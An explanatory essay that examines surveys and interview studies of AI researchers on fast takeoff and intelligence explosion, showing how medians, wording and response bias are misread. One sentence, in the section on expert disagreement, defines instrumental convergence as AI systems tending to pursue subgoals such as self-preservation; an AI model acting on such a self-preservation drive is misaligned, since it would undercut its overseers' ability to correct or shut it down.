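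In their journal version, Grace and colleagues summarize these answers together with those to a third question, on whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. They write that the median respondent "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion, but did give substantial credence" to one. The two-year medians support this summary, although "substantial" is fair for 20% and slightly overstates 10%.

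The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, and a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI in the same period. Quoting the 20% as the probability of superhuman AI therefore doubles the actual estimate. The two estimates are compatible because millions of machines that only matched human researchers, working around the clock, could speed up technology enormously before any of them was vastly better than people at every profession. At least half of the respondents gave explosive progress a probability of 20% or more, so they either widely took it seriously or were divided over it.

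Both outcomes become likely over 30 years. Explosive progress was at least a dominant view in all three surveys, with more than half of respondents giving it a probability of 80% or more. The view that AI would be vastly better than humans was borderline in 2016, when the median probability was exactly 50%, and narrowly dominant in 2022, when the median was 60%. That still leaves a 40% chance that AI would not be vastly better than humans three decades after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. A large part of the field therefore thought a very slow takeoff was a real possibility.

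If the chance of AI becoming vastly better than humans were the same in every year after HLMI, the median answer of 60% over 30 years would imply a chance of 1 − 0.4^(2/30), or about 6%, in the first two years. The median answer for two years was 10%. For explosive progress, the median of 80% over 30 years would imply about 10% in the first two years, and the median answer was 20%. So researchers seem to have put extra weight on the period just after HLMI, as they would if they gave some credence to a rapid feedback loop and otherwise expected a gradual process. The most-cited authors in the Müller–Bostrom survey put almost no extra weight on that period. Their 50% over 30 years implies 4.5% in the first two, and they answered 5%. These differences between rounded medians are small, so they are weak evidence at most.

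### Why the odds stayed the same

Researchers' median estimates of the chance of a two-year takeoff did not change between 2016 and 2023, but their forecasts of when HLMI would arrive did. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. The 2023 survey polled a similar group fourteen months later, after ChatGPT's release, and the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

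Most of the 2023 respondents were also new to the question. Half had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so they started in about 2018 or later, after the first survey. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Repeat respondents therefore do not fully explain why the medians stayed constant, and neither does AI Impacts' choice of whom to invite.

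One explanation is that researchers treat timelines and takeoff speeds as separate subjects. ChatGPT was evidence that machines might reach human level sooner than expected, but much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards, because no one had yet seen a human-level system try to improve itself.

Someone who changed only her forecast of when HLMI will arrive would still have changed her estimate of the risk of a fast takeoff by a given year. If she adopts the combined forecast and gives a 10% chance to a two-year takeoff whenever HLMI arrives, her probability that HLMI arrives by 2047 and leads to a fast takeoff is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. On the 2016 forecast, she would have reached 5% only in 2061, fourteen years later, although the chance of HLMI leading to a fast takeoff is the same in both cases.

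The answers may also have stayed stable because people tend to give the same round numbers when they haven't thought much about a question. Only about one in ten respondents in 2023 said they had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A busy researcher who thinks superhuman AI is unlikely but possible within two years of human-level AI may well write 10%, whatever has happened in the field that year. If so, the stability reflects a steady first reaction to fast takeoff rather than a considered judgement.

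Because many respondents answer in round numbers, the median can also stay the same while opinions change. Imagine a survey in which 40% of respondents put the chance of a fast takeoff below 10%, 20% put it at exactly 10%, and 40% put it higher. If 9% of the sample then changed their answer from 1% to 60%, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would rise by about five points and the share who expect a fast takeoff would rise by nine. A shift like this could have happened between 2016 and 2023 without changing the medians, but a large one, such as half the field coming to expect a fast takeoff, would have changed them.

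All of these answers are now dated. The newest systems the 2023 respondents could have used were from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The full paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, so citing it as "a 2025 survey" can make the answers look two years more recent than they are. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025. The 2023 medians are good evidence of what conference authors thought at the time, but weaker evidence of their views after three more years of progress.

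### Surveys about worry and policy

Other surveys of AI researchers have covered risk but not the odds of a fast takeoff, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about fast takeoff.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation answers the title question with "our survey suggests not". This is not evidence that researchers reject fast takeoff, because the open question asked only for their greatest worry, and someone who gives fast takeoff a 20% chance may worry more about something that is already happening. The UCL team says the answers were valuable for what they showed about researchers' perceptions of risk, not for their power to predict.

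Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, in which 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Because the question used the word "plausible", respondents could agree even if they thought such a catastrophe was unlikely. The question also didn't cover how quickly AI would go from human-level to superhuman.

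In the most recent result, Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Support for a slowdown was therefore dominant among the people questioned. The result can't be used to grade support for the fast takeoff view, because it gives no probability that superhuman AI would follow HLMI within two years.

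The AI Impacts surveys show the same gap between precautions and forecasts. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, yet 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That share had risen from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the median probability of a two-year takeoff stayed at 10%, so a general shift toward expecting fast takeoff doesn't explain the increase.

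Researchers may want a slowdown for reasons other than fast takeoff. When AI Impacts listed eleven possible harms in 2023, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Neither harm requires superhuman AI, so a researcher could vote to stop frontier development because of them and still think takeoff would last for decades. Another might expect a fast takeoff but oppose a pause, perhaps because she thinks less careful developers would ignore it.

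The 2026 result may still show a change of mood. In 2023, AI Impacts asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The 2026 majority for slowing or stopping is well above that 35%. The comparison is rough, because the 2023 question asked about optimism instead of policy and didn't offer a complete stop, and the two surveys drew on different samples. Even if the whole difference is real, it could come from greater worry about existing systems, earlier expected dates for human-level AI, or a higher estimated probability of fast takeoff. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by repeating the two-year question in a new survey.

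## How survey answers are misread

Writers can use the same survey to argue that AI researchers expect an intelligence explosion or that they dismiss one, depending on which answers they combine and which words they leave out. Much of the confusion comes from a question in the AI Impacts surveys that asked researchers to judge an argument, although readers wanted a prediction.

### The middle answer

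The argument was that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents chose one of five bands to show how likely they thought it was to be "broadly correct". The 2016 shares below are those the blog Slate Star Codex quoted when the first results came out. The 2022 shares come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). That report also lists 2016 shares of 22% for the middle band and 25% for the lowest, each one point different from the blog's figures.

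| Answer | 2016 (232 people) | 2022 (386 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% |

In 2016, 29% of respondents called the argument likely or quite likely, 21% gave it about even odds, and half called it unlikely or quite unlikely. Counting the middle group as supporters puts support at half of respondents, while leaving them out puts it at 29%. A writer who wanted the argument to look like a fringe view could report only the "quite likely" answers, which came from 12% of respondents in 2016 and 7% in 2022.

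AI Impacts reported that 54% of respondents in 2022 chose one of the top three bands, and correctly described this as the share who gave the argument a probability above 40%. The share who gave it 50% or more could be anywhere from 33%, if everyone in the middle band meant a probability below 50%, to 54%, if nobody did.

Press reports have claimed that 53% of AI researchers think an intelligence explosion is "at least 50% likely". Grace and colleagues published the distribution of the 2023 answers only as a bar chart, so the figure most likely comes from adding its top three bars. If so, it counts anyone who meant 45% as having said at least 50%. The median answer was in the middle band, so at most half of the 299 respondents called the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely. Even 53% isn't a clear majority, because the sampling error with that many respondents is nearly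 six percentage points either way.

Slate Star Codex handled the middle band more carefully. It counted half of the 2016 respondents in that band as leaning toward the argument, and estimated that about 40% of researchers thought it more likely right than wrong. The same method gives about 44% for 2022. Both estimates assume that people in the middle band were spread evenly across it. If most of them meant exactly 50%, the shares are closer to 29% and 33%. On any of these estimates, researchers were divided over the argument.

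Opinion also changed less between the two surveys than the individual rows suggest. The share who called the argument "likely" rose nine points, but the share who called it "quite likely" fell five. Their total rose from 29% to 33%, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples this small.

### "Could" and "will"

The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress over ten times faster in less than five years.

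A researcher can accept this whole argument and still not expect a fast takeoff. The argument applies only if AI systems do nearly all research, and machines could reach HLMI without being used that way. Even if they were, the feedback loop only "could" speed up progress, and a shortage of chips or a new law might stop it. The speedup could also take up to five years rather than two, and it would mean faster technological progress, not necessarily superhuman AI.

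Summaries often lose these conditions. Slate Star Codex estimated that 40% of researchers accepted the argument, then described that 40% as giving better-than-even odds that AI, once above human level, "will 'explode'" and suddenly become vastly more intelligent than people. The survey's argument doesn't mention sudden change or the intelligence of the resulting systems. Even Grace and colleagues turned the argument into a forecast in a chart caption, which describes respondents as judging how likely it is that progress "becomes" more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI. Their journal version also reverses the chart's percentages, labelling "quite likely" as 0–20% and "quite unlikely" as 81–100%, so readers who relied on the numbers would get respondents' views of the argument backwards.

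Judging an argument is different from forecasting its result, which helps explain an apparent contradiction. The median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about even odds of being right, but gave only a 10% chance to vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI. Slate Star Codex found this baffling and suggested that researchers might think the argument sound but still not expect the result, or might not know what "intelligence explosion" means. The second explanation can't be right, because the question didn't contain the phrase. In the questionnaire that AI Impacts used in 2022, the phrase appears only as the name of a block of questions.

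An example shows that the other explanation works. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the argument is correct, meaning that the loop would be powerful enough to speed up progress tenfold. If it is powerful enough, she sees a 60% chance that nothing would prevent the speed-up, so her probability of a tenfold speed-up within five years of HLMI is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. She expects two thirds of such speed-ups to come in the first two years, so her probability for two years is 20%. She thinks that in half of those cases AI would by then be vastly better than people at every profession, which gives 10%. Her answers are consistent, and they match the survey's medians for the argument, for explosive progress within two years and for superhuman AI within two years.

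Her answers are consistent only because she takes "could" to mean that the loop would be strong enough. If she took it to mean only that the speed-up can't be ruled out, she should have called the argument almost certainly correct, since she gives the speed-up a 30% chance. Few respondents chose the highest probability band, so most of them probably didn't read "could" in that weak sense. Some may have read it as "probably would", which would make their answers closer to forecasts than the wording suggests. The survey can't show how many people used each reading.

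The three medians come from groups that only partly overlap, and perhaps nobody gave all three answers, so the example doesn't prove that real respondents were consistent either.

Many respondents seem not to have thought through what HLMI involves. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer was 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, but 50 years for a 50% chance that machines could fully replace AI researchers. HLMI can do every task better than human workers, so it can't arrive before machines that can do AI research. Different people answered the two questions, but random groups should give roughly compatible answers. If respondents don't picture HLMI as able to do their own job, they may leave out the feedback loop when they estimate what would happen next. In that case, more thought would raise their 10% estimate for a two-year takeoff.

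The outcome question, however, defines "vastly better than humans" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". A machine that only matched the best engineers at a thousandth of their cost would qualify, although it wouldn't be superhuman in the sense that matters for fast takeoff. Anyone who noticed this should have given a higher probability than for vastly more capable AI alone. The median was still only 10%, so respondents either thought even this easier condition was unlikely to be met or overlooked the words "or vastly cheaper".

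### When 50% means "I don't know"

Some people who answer 50% aren't stating a probability. Surveys that ask for probabilities often get a surprising number of 50s. In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin concluded that many people have the phrase "fifty-fifty" in mind and use it to say they have no idea. There were fewer excess 50s when people answered on an explicit scale from 0 to 100% than when they could write any number.

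The AI Impacts question about the argument had no "don't know" option. Undecided researchers could skip it, but people usually answer the questions they see, and "about even chance" is an obvious choice for someone with no opinion. That answer would look the same as one from a researcher who had weighed the argument and found it as likely right as wrong.

The distribution doesn't suggest that many undecided people chose the middle band. It got 21% of respondents in both years, about what each band would get if people chose at random, and less than "unlikely" got. The bands also showed percentages, which should have discouraged vague answers. But a few undecided people could change the headline result. If 9 of the 21 points in the middle band in 2022 came from people who meant "I don't know", leaving them out would put 46 of the remaining 91 points, just over half, in the two lowest bands.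 The median answer would then change from "about even chance" to "unlikely".

The question about superhuman AI was more prone to this problem because respondents typed a number into a blank, and some may have written 50% because they didn't know. The result for superhuman AI within two years of HLMI is still fairly reliable, since the median was 10% and such answers could only have raised it. The 2016 result for superhuman AI within 30 years of HLMI is more doubtful because its median was exactly 50%.

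### Probabilities reported as shares of experts

"The median expert gives fast takeoff a 10% chance" and "10% of experts expect fast takeoff" sound similar, but the first is about a probability and the second is about a share of experts. If every expert gave fast takeoff a 10% chance, the first statement would be true and the second would be false, because no expert would expect it.

Slate Star Codex came close to confusing a share of people with a probability. It correctly reported the median as a 10% probability, but then asked why the question about superhuman AI was "so much less popular" than the argument, which 40% of experts had accepted. That comparison doesn't show how much less popular it was, because only the 40% is a share of people. The median probabilities were about 50% for the argument and 10% for the outcome. About 40% of people thought the argument more likely right than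 wrong, but the share who thought the same of the outcome can't be worked out from its median. That share may by coincidence have been near a tenth, as it probably was in the Müller–Bostrom survey.

Answers about catastrophic risk show how much a median probability can differ from the share of respondents who hold a view. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues reported that 58% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance, 38% at least 10%, and one in ten at least 25%. A reporter could accurately write that most researchers see a real risk of catastrophe, or that nine in ten put the risk below one in four. None of these figures supports the claim that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

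Multiplying shares from survey answers can also mislead. Slate Star Codex estimated that half of experts gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 40% accepted the intelligence explosion, and 70% agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that AI with badly chosen goals is an important problem. It multiplied these shares to estimate that 14% of experts held all three views. The blog acknowledged that it didn't have the individual answers, and without them the calculation is only a guess. The true share could be as high as 40% if the same people tended to hold all three views, or zero if the groups overlapped as little as possible.

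### The LEAP dispute

In November 2025, critics found a different problem in a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks experts for forecasts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and reduces years of research to days or weeks.

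The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the survey had instead asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

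A predicted vote share can be very different from a probability. The post gives the example of an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning. Its other example is a survey asking experts what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all volcanologists will agree by then, so an expert who thinks an eruption is slightly more likely than not should answer about 100%, and one who thinks it is slightly less likely than not should answer about 0%.

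One of the report's authors defended the method on the forum, but noted that such posts aren't official statements. Nobody can measure objectively which scenario best describes the world in 2030, so the institute planned to score forecasts against the panel's later judgement, which would let it reward people for accuracy. The author maintained that the results could still be expressed as the probability that a scenario would best match reality.

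The defence works under certain conditions. Suppose a panellist gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous in 2030. The scenario will then get either every vote or none, and its average share, weighted by her probabilities, is 23%. Her answer equals her probability if she reports that average, but she will say 0% if she reports the most likely result. A colleague who is certain that progress will be moderate would also answer 23% if he expected 23% of the panel to overrate that progress and vote for "rapid".

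Predicting a vote also requires knowing what colleagues think, and AI researchers may not be good at this. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 44% of 671 respondents said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. Yet respondents' forecasts varied widely. A researcher's impression of what the field believes, even if sincere, is therefore weak evidence of a consensus.

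By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording is less striking than the original, but it describes the answers people gave.

The post also objected that panellists had no option for little or no progress. Its author considered even the slow scenario ambitious, and worried that calling it "slow" would make faster progress seem normal. The report's author replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Neither side could settle how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers without giving other panellists a different set. Even a correct probability for the rapid scenario would mainly concern timelines, since the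 question was about what AI would be like in 2030, not how soon superhuman AI would follow HLMI.

### Wording effects and missing respondents

The AI Impacts surveys have faced more general criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of the 2023 questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes. He said almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion. Dietterich liked some of the questions, but thought the survey focused too much on how worried people should be rather than on careful analysis of the risks. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it.

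The objection about HLMI hardly applies to the takeoff questions, which have to assume human-level AI because they are about what would follow it. But the results can mislead if they are reported without that assumption. A report that researchers see "a 10% chance of superhuman AI" within two years of some date would overstate the estimate of anyone who doubts that HLMI will have arrived by then. Answers from people who think HLMI is impossible are harder to interpret, because these people have to estimate the consequences of something they don't believe can happen. They could explain their answers in the questionnaire's comment box, but the comments don't affect the median.

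Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, replied to critics in an October 2025 FAQ for AI Impacts. She argued that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the method was. She accepted that her team's terse description of the 2022 survey might have contributed to those misunderstandings.

The 15% of researchers who answered in 2023 may have thought differently from the 85% who didn't, but a low response rate doesn't by itself show that a survey is biased. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, like theirs, could expect about 10%. They also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations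 were also less likely to take part.

The shortage of industry researchers could lower the survey's estimate of how many researchers expect a fast takeoff, since the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. But the effect is probably small. Suppose that 20% of industry researchers and 10% of academics expect a fast takeoff, and that industry researchers make up 25% of non-respondents and 15% of respondents. The survey's estimate would then be 11.5%, while the true figure for everyone invited would be about 12.4%.

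These checks can't rule out every kind of bias. Two academics of the same age, in the same country and with the same number of citations can have opposite views on AI, and the one who finds the subject silly may be more likely to delete the email. The invitation was vague about the topic, but it linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out what to expect. The $50 payment for about 16 minutes' work should have attracted some people who didn't care about the subject. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample.

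The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents when HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely HLMI was by a given year. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. AI Impacts used both versions to measure this effect, and combined the answers for its main forecast.

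AI Impacts asked about takeoff only by fixing a number of years and asking for a probability. Respondents give later dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked this way. If AI Impacts had instead asked how many years after HLMI there would be a 50% chance of superhuman AI, the answers might have implied a faster takeoff, but no survey has compared the two versions.

Other changes in wording could lower the estimate. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' expertise and training in mathematics may make them less susceptible to such effects. Even so, the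 median of 10% for a two-year takeoff is best read as a rough figure. It is reasonable evidence that most respondents thought a fast takeoff unlikely but possible, but not evidence that they would reject odds of 5% or 20%.

### A checklist for headlines

Anyone who reads that AI researchers believe something about takeoff can check the claim with a few questions:

1. Who answered, how many were invited, and when? Answers from 2023 don't show what researchers think now.
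2. Does the percentage count people, or is it a probability that people gave?
3. If it counts people, did the writer add those who chose the middle answer to one side?
4. Were respondents predicting an outcome, judging an argument or guessing what their colleagues would say?
5. Did the question contain words such as "if", "could" or "plausible" that are missing from the headline?
6. How long was the period, and did it start today, at HLMI or at some weaker kind of AI?
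7. Has anyone asked the same thing in different words, and did the answer change?

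## Where laboratories, universities and forecasters differ

The AI Impacts surveys pooled professors, engineers and company scientists and reported a single median. That median can hide a disagreement between the people who build the most capable systems and the other respondents. The surveys also left out professional forecasters, who may never have trained a model but have more practice estimating probabilities.

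### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues looked most closely at what separates these groups. They invited 182 researchers to interviews about AI systems that automate AI research, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly improves itself), eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. Seven worked at frontier companies (which Field and colleagues defined as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

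Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many said it makes other risks worse, or feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand and control it. But 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, such as whether there will be enough computing power, so at least 11 people both named the risk and expressed such doubts. These doubts don't necessarily mean they rejected the idea, since someone who expects an explosion can also name the likeliest obstacle to it.

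Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of AI achieving recursive self-improvement, though elsewhere in the paper Field and colleagues write that all but one acknowledged the possibility. By either count, more than nine in ten thought it could happen, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will happen.

None of this measures belief in fast takeoff. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. Their definition had no time limit, and they didn't ask for a probability. Nearly all participants were comfortable talking about an explosion as the natural result of automating AI research, but they differed widely on how quickly it would unfold. The interviewers came closest to the two-year question when they asked participants to compare their expectations with *AI 2027*, a scenario in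 which AI goes from roughly human-level to superintelligent within a year, but they didn't publish a tally of the answers.

### Frontier companies and everyone else

Most researchers at the frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several thought automating AI research would take conceptual breakthroughs. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth.

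Both sides had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A scientist at a frontier company objected to the "all or nothing" picture, in which self-improvement suddenly starts working one day, and expected a much more gradual process. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning publicly that automated research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

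Seven company researchers and nine academics are too few to measure the size of the split. Even if six of the seven company researchers and only three of the nine academics had expected explosive growth, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if employer made no difference. Field and colleagues also chose participants for variety and deliberately included contrarians, so the proportions aren't estimates for any larger group. One author alone devised the categories for the answers, and the AI system Claude sorted the answers into them for the charts. Field and colleagues say they make no definitive claim about a consensus.

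A larger survey suggests that views don't divide between universities and industry in general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 people with a background in machine learning rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

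| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

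People in industry answered much like academics, though the views of an engineer at an ordinary software firm aren't good evidence of what frontier companies believe. Safety researchers answered differently, but probably only seven of them answered these questions, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. AI Impacts also found no large difference between industry and academia on risk in 2023, when the median respondent in both gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similar.

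Field didn't ask about takeoff either, but the answers again show that concern about a risk differs from belief in it. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Field attributes scepticism to unfamiliarity. Of those surveyed, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the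 variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who find the subject silly don't read about it. And when Field gave each participant a short passage to read, usually an argument about AI risk, their opinions hardly changed. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the disagreement over risk, but that doesn't mean academics would come to expect a fast takeoff if they read more about it.

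### What three per cent can show

The University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), is the largest of these studies and the easiest to read too much into. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Only 3.4% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

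The 3.4% figure for existential risk looks less like a dismissal when compared with the most common worry, malicious use, which only 10.6% named. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories could cover up to 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use, though the true figure is lower if some answers fell into more than one category. Worries about AI are spread widely even when people can name several. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three areas of risk, and no area attracted more than 26.8% of them.

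The figure is even weaker evidence about takeoff, since someone who expects a fast one can still worry most about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 51% of researchers thought AGI inevitable and 24% did not, though the survey did not define the term or give a date. Only about 5% of those who thought it inevitable, and 1% of those who didn't, named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, so researchers' chief worries are a poor guide to what they expect.

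O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers for probabilities, which they think hides the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for its own, and that the London team left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only AI Impacts asked about takeoff, so only its survey provides direct evidence on that question.

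### Why insiders might see it differently

The explanation that most favours the companies is that their scientists have better access. They work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, and they have watched several rounds of predictions fail. One former company scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories remember the arguments sceptics made two and four years ago, and that those arguments "just turned out to be false". If access explains the split, academics should move towards the company scientists' view as they get to use the same systems. They could have to wait longer for future systems, however. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research to themselves. The results section gives a lower count, half of the 20 participants who addressed the question clearly.

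O'Donovan and colleagues expect closeness to have the opposite effect, citing a finding from the sociology of technology that the people nearest a technology tend to be the least certain about it ("distance lends enchantment"). Their evidence, though, is that researchers' opinions are more varied than the public debate. They didn't compare frontier scientists with other researchers, and the interviews suggest that frontier scientists are more confident on this subject.

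Companies may also attract people who already expect a fast takeoff. Several participants at the laboratories mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for frontier companies. Such selection can produce a large gap without changing anybody's mind. If 100 of 1,000 academics expect a fast takeoff, and a new company hires 50 of them and 50 of the others, then half the company expects a fast takeoff, compared with 50 of the remaining 900 academics, or under 6%. An outsider would be wrong to attribute the company's 50% to inside knowledge.

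The more sceptical participants also pointed out that frontier companies answer to investors rather than reviewers, and have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Employees who own shares may want to believe that their product is about to transform the world. Former employees are a useful check because they have worked at these companies but no longer draw a salary from them. The four whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research is. This could mean that people become less convinced after they leave, but there are several other possible explanations, including that people who already had doubts are more likely to leave.

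Academics have reasons to lean the other way, towards scepticism. AI has a long record of broken promises, and peer review rewards people for finding fault. One professor described scepticism as part of the culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Some caution is sensible given AI's history, but if an academic would have been sceptical whatever the evidence, their scepticism tells us little about takeoff. The same is true of the enthusiasm of someone who would have been keen anyway.

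Researchers' views may depend as much on their country as on their employer. A professor in China told the interviewers that people there don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications. Participants with European backgrounds described similar doubts. Field and colleagues rightly call this evidence speculative, since it rests on a few people's accounts of what others around them think.

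### What people keep to themselves

Concern about reputation can keep researchers from voicing their opinions, as well as shape what they believe. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company scientist thought that such academics might lose funding. By contrast, participants said that leaders at the frontier companies encourage these discussions. Doubters there might keep quiet instead, since they gain little by calling the idea nonsense when their employer's plans depend on it.

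If people who hold the minority view at universities and companies stay silent, the two groups will look further apart than they are. Suppose 30% of a university department expects a fast takeoff, but only one in five of them says so, while all the doubters speak freely. About 8% of those who speak would then expect a fast takeoff. Suppose also that 60% of people at a company expect one and all say so, while half of the doubters stay silent. There, 75% of those who speak would expect one. The real gap is 30 percentage points, but the gap among those who speak is 67.

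Anonymity should shrink a gap caused by fear of public ridicule. Field and colleagues promised it to their participants, and academics still sounded more doubtful, so that fear can't be the whole explanation. But the interviewers knew who the participants were, and someone who has spent years sounding sensible may keep doing so out of habit. A better test would be to ask researchers confidentially for their own probability of fast takeoff and their guess at a typical colleague's. If academics answered 20% for themselves and 5% for their colleagues, many of them would be hiding how likely they think it is.

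Thomas Dietterich objected to the AI Impacts survey questions and declined to answer after reading them, according to Scientific American. AI Impacts knows of a few such cases. Based on a tiny informal poll, opinions might explain about 10% of refusals, though AI Impacts thinks that figure is too high. Even if it were right, the effect on a survey with a 15% response rate would be small, because those refusals would come from 8.5% of everyone invited. If none of these people expected a fast takeoff, and 10% of everyone else did, the true share would be about 9.2% instead of 10%. Refusals could matter much more in the interview study, where 157 of 182 people didn't take part and the invitations went to people with a known interest in the subject.

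### Panels of specialists

Forecasting panels avoid some of these problems because they collect numerical forecasts that can be scored later. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Participants estimated how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast for two years at some point before 2029.

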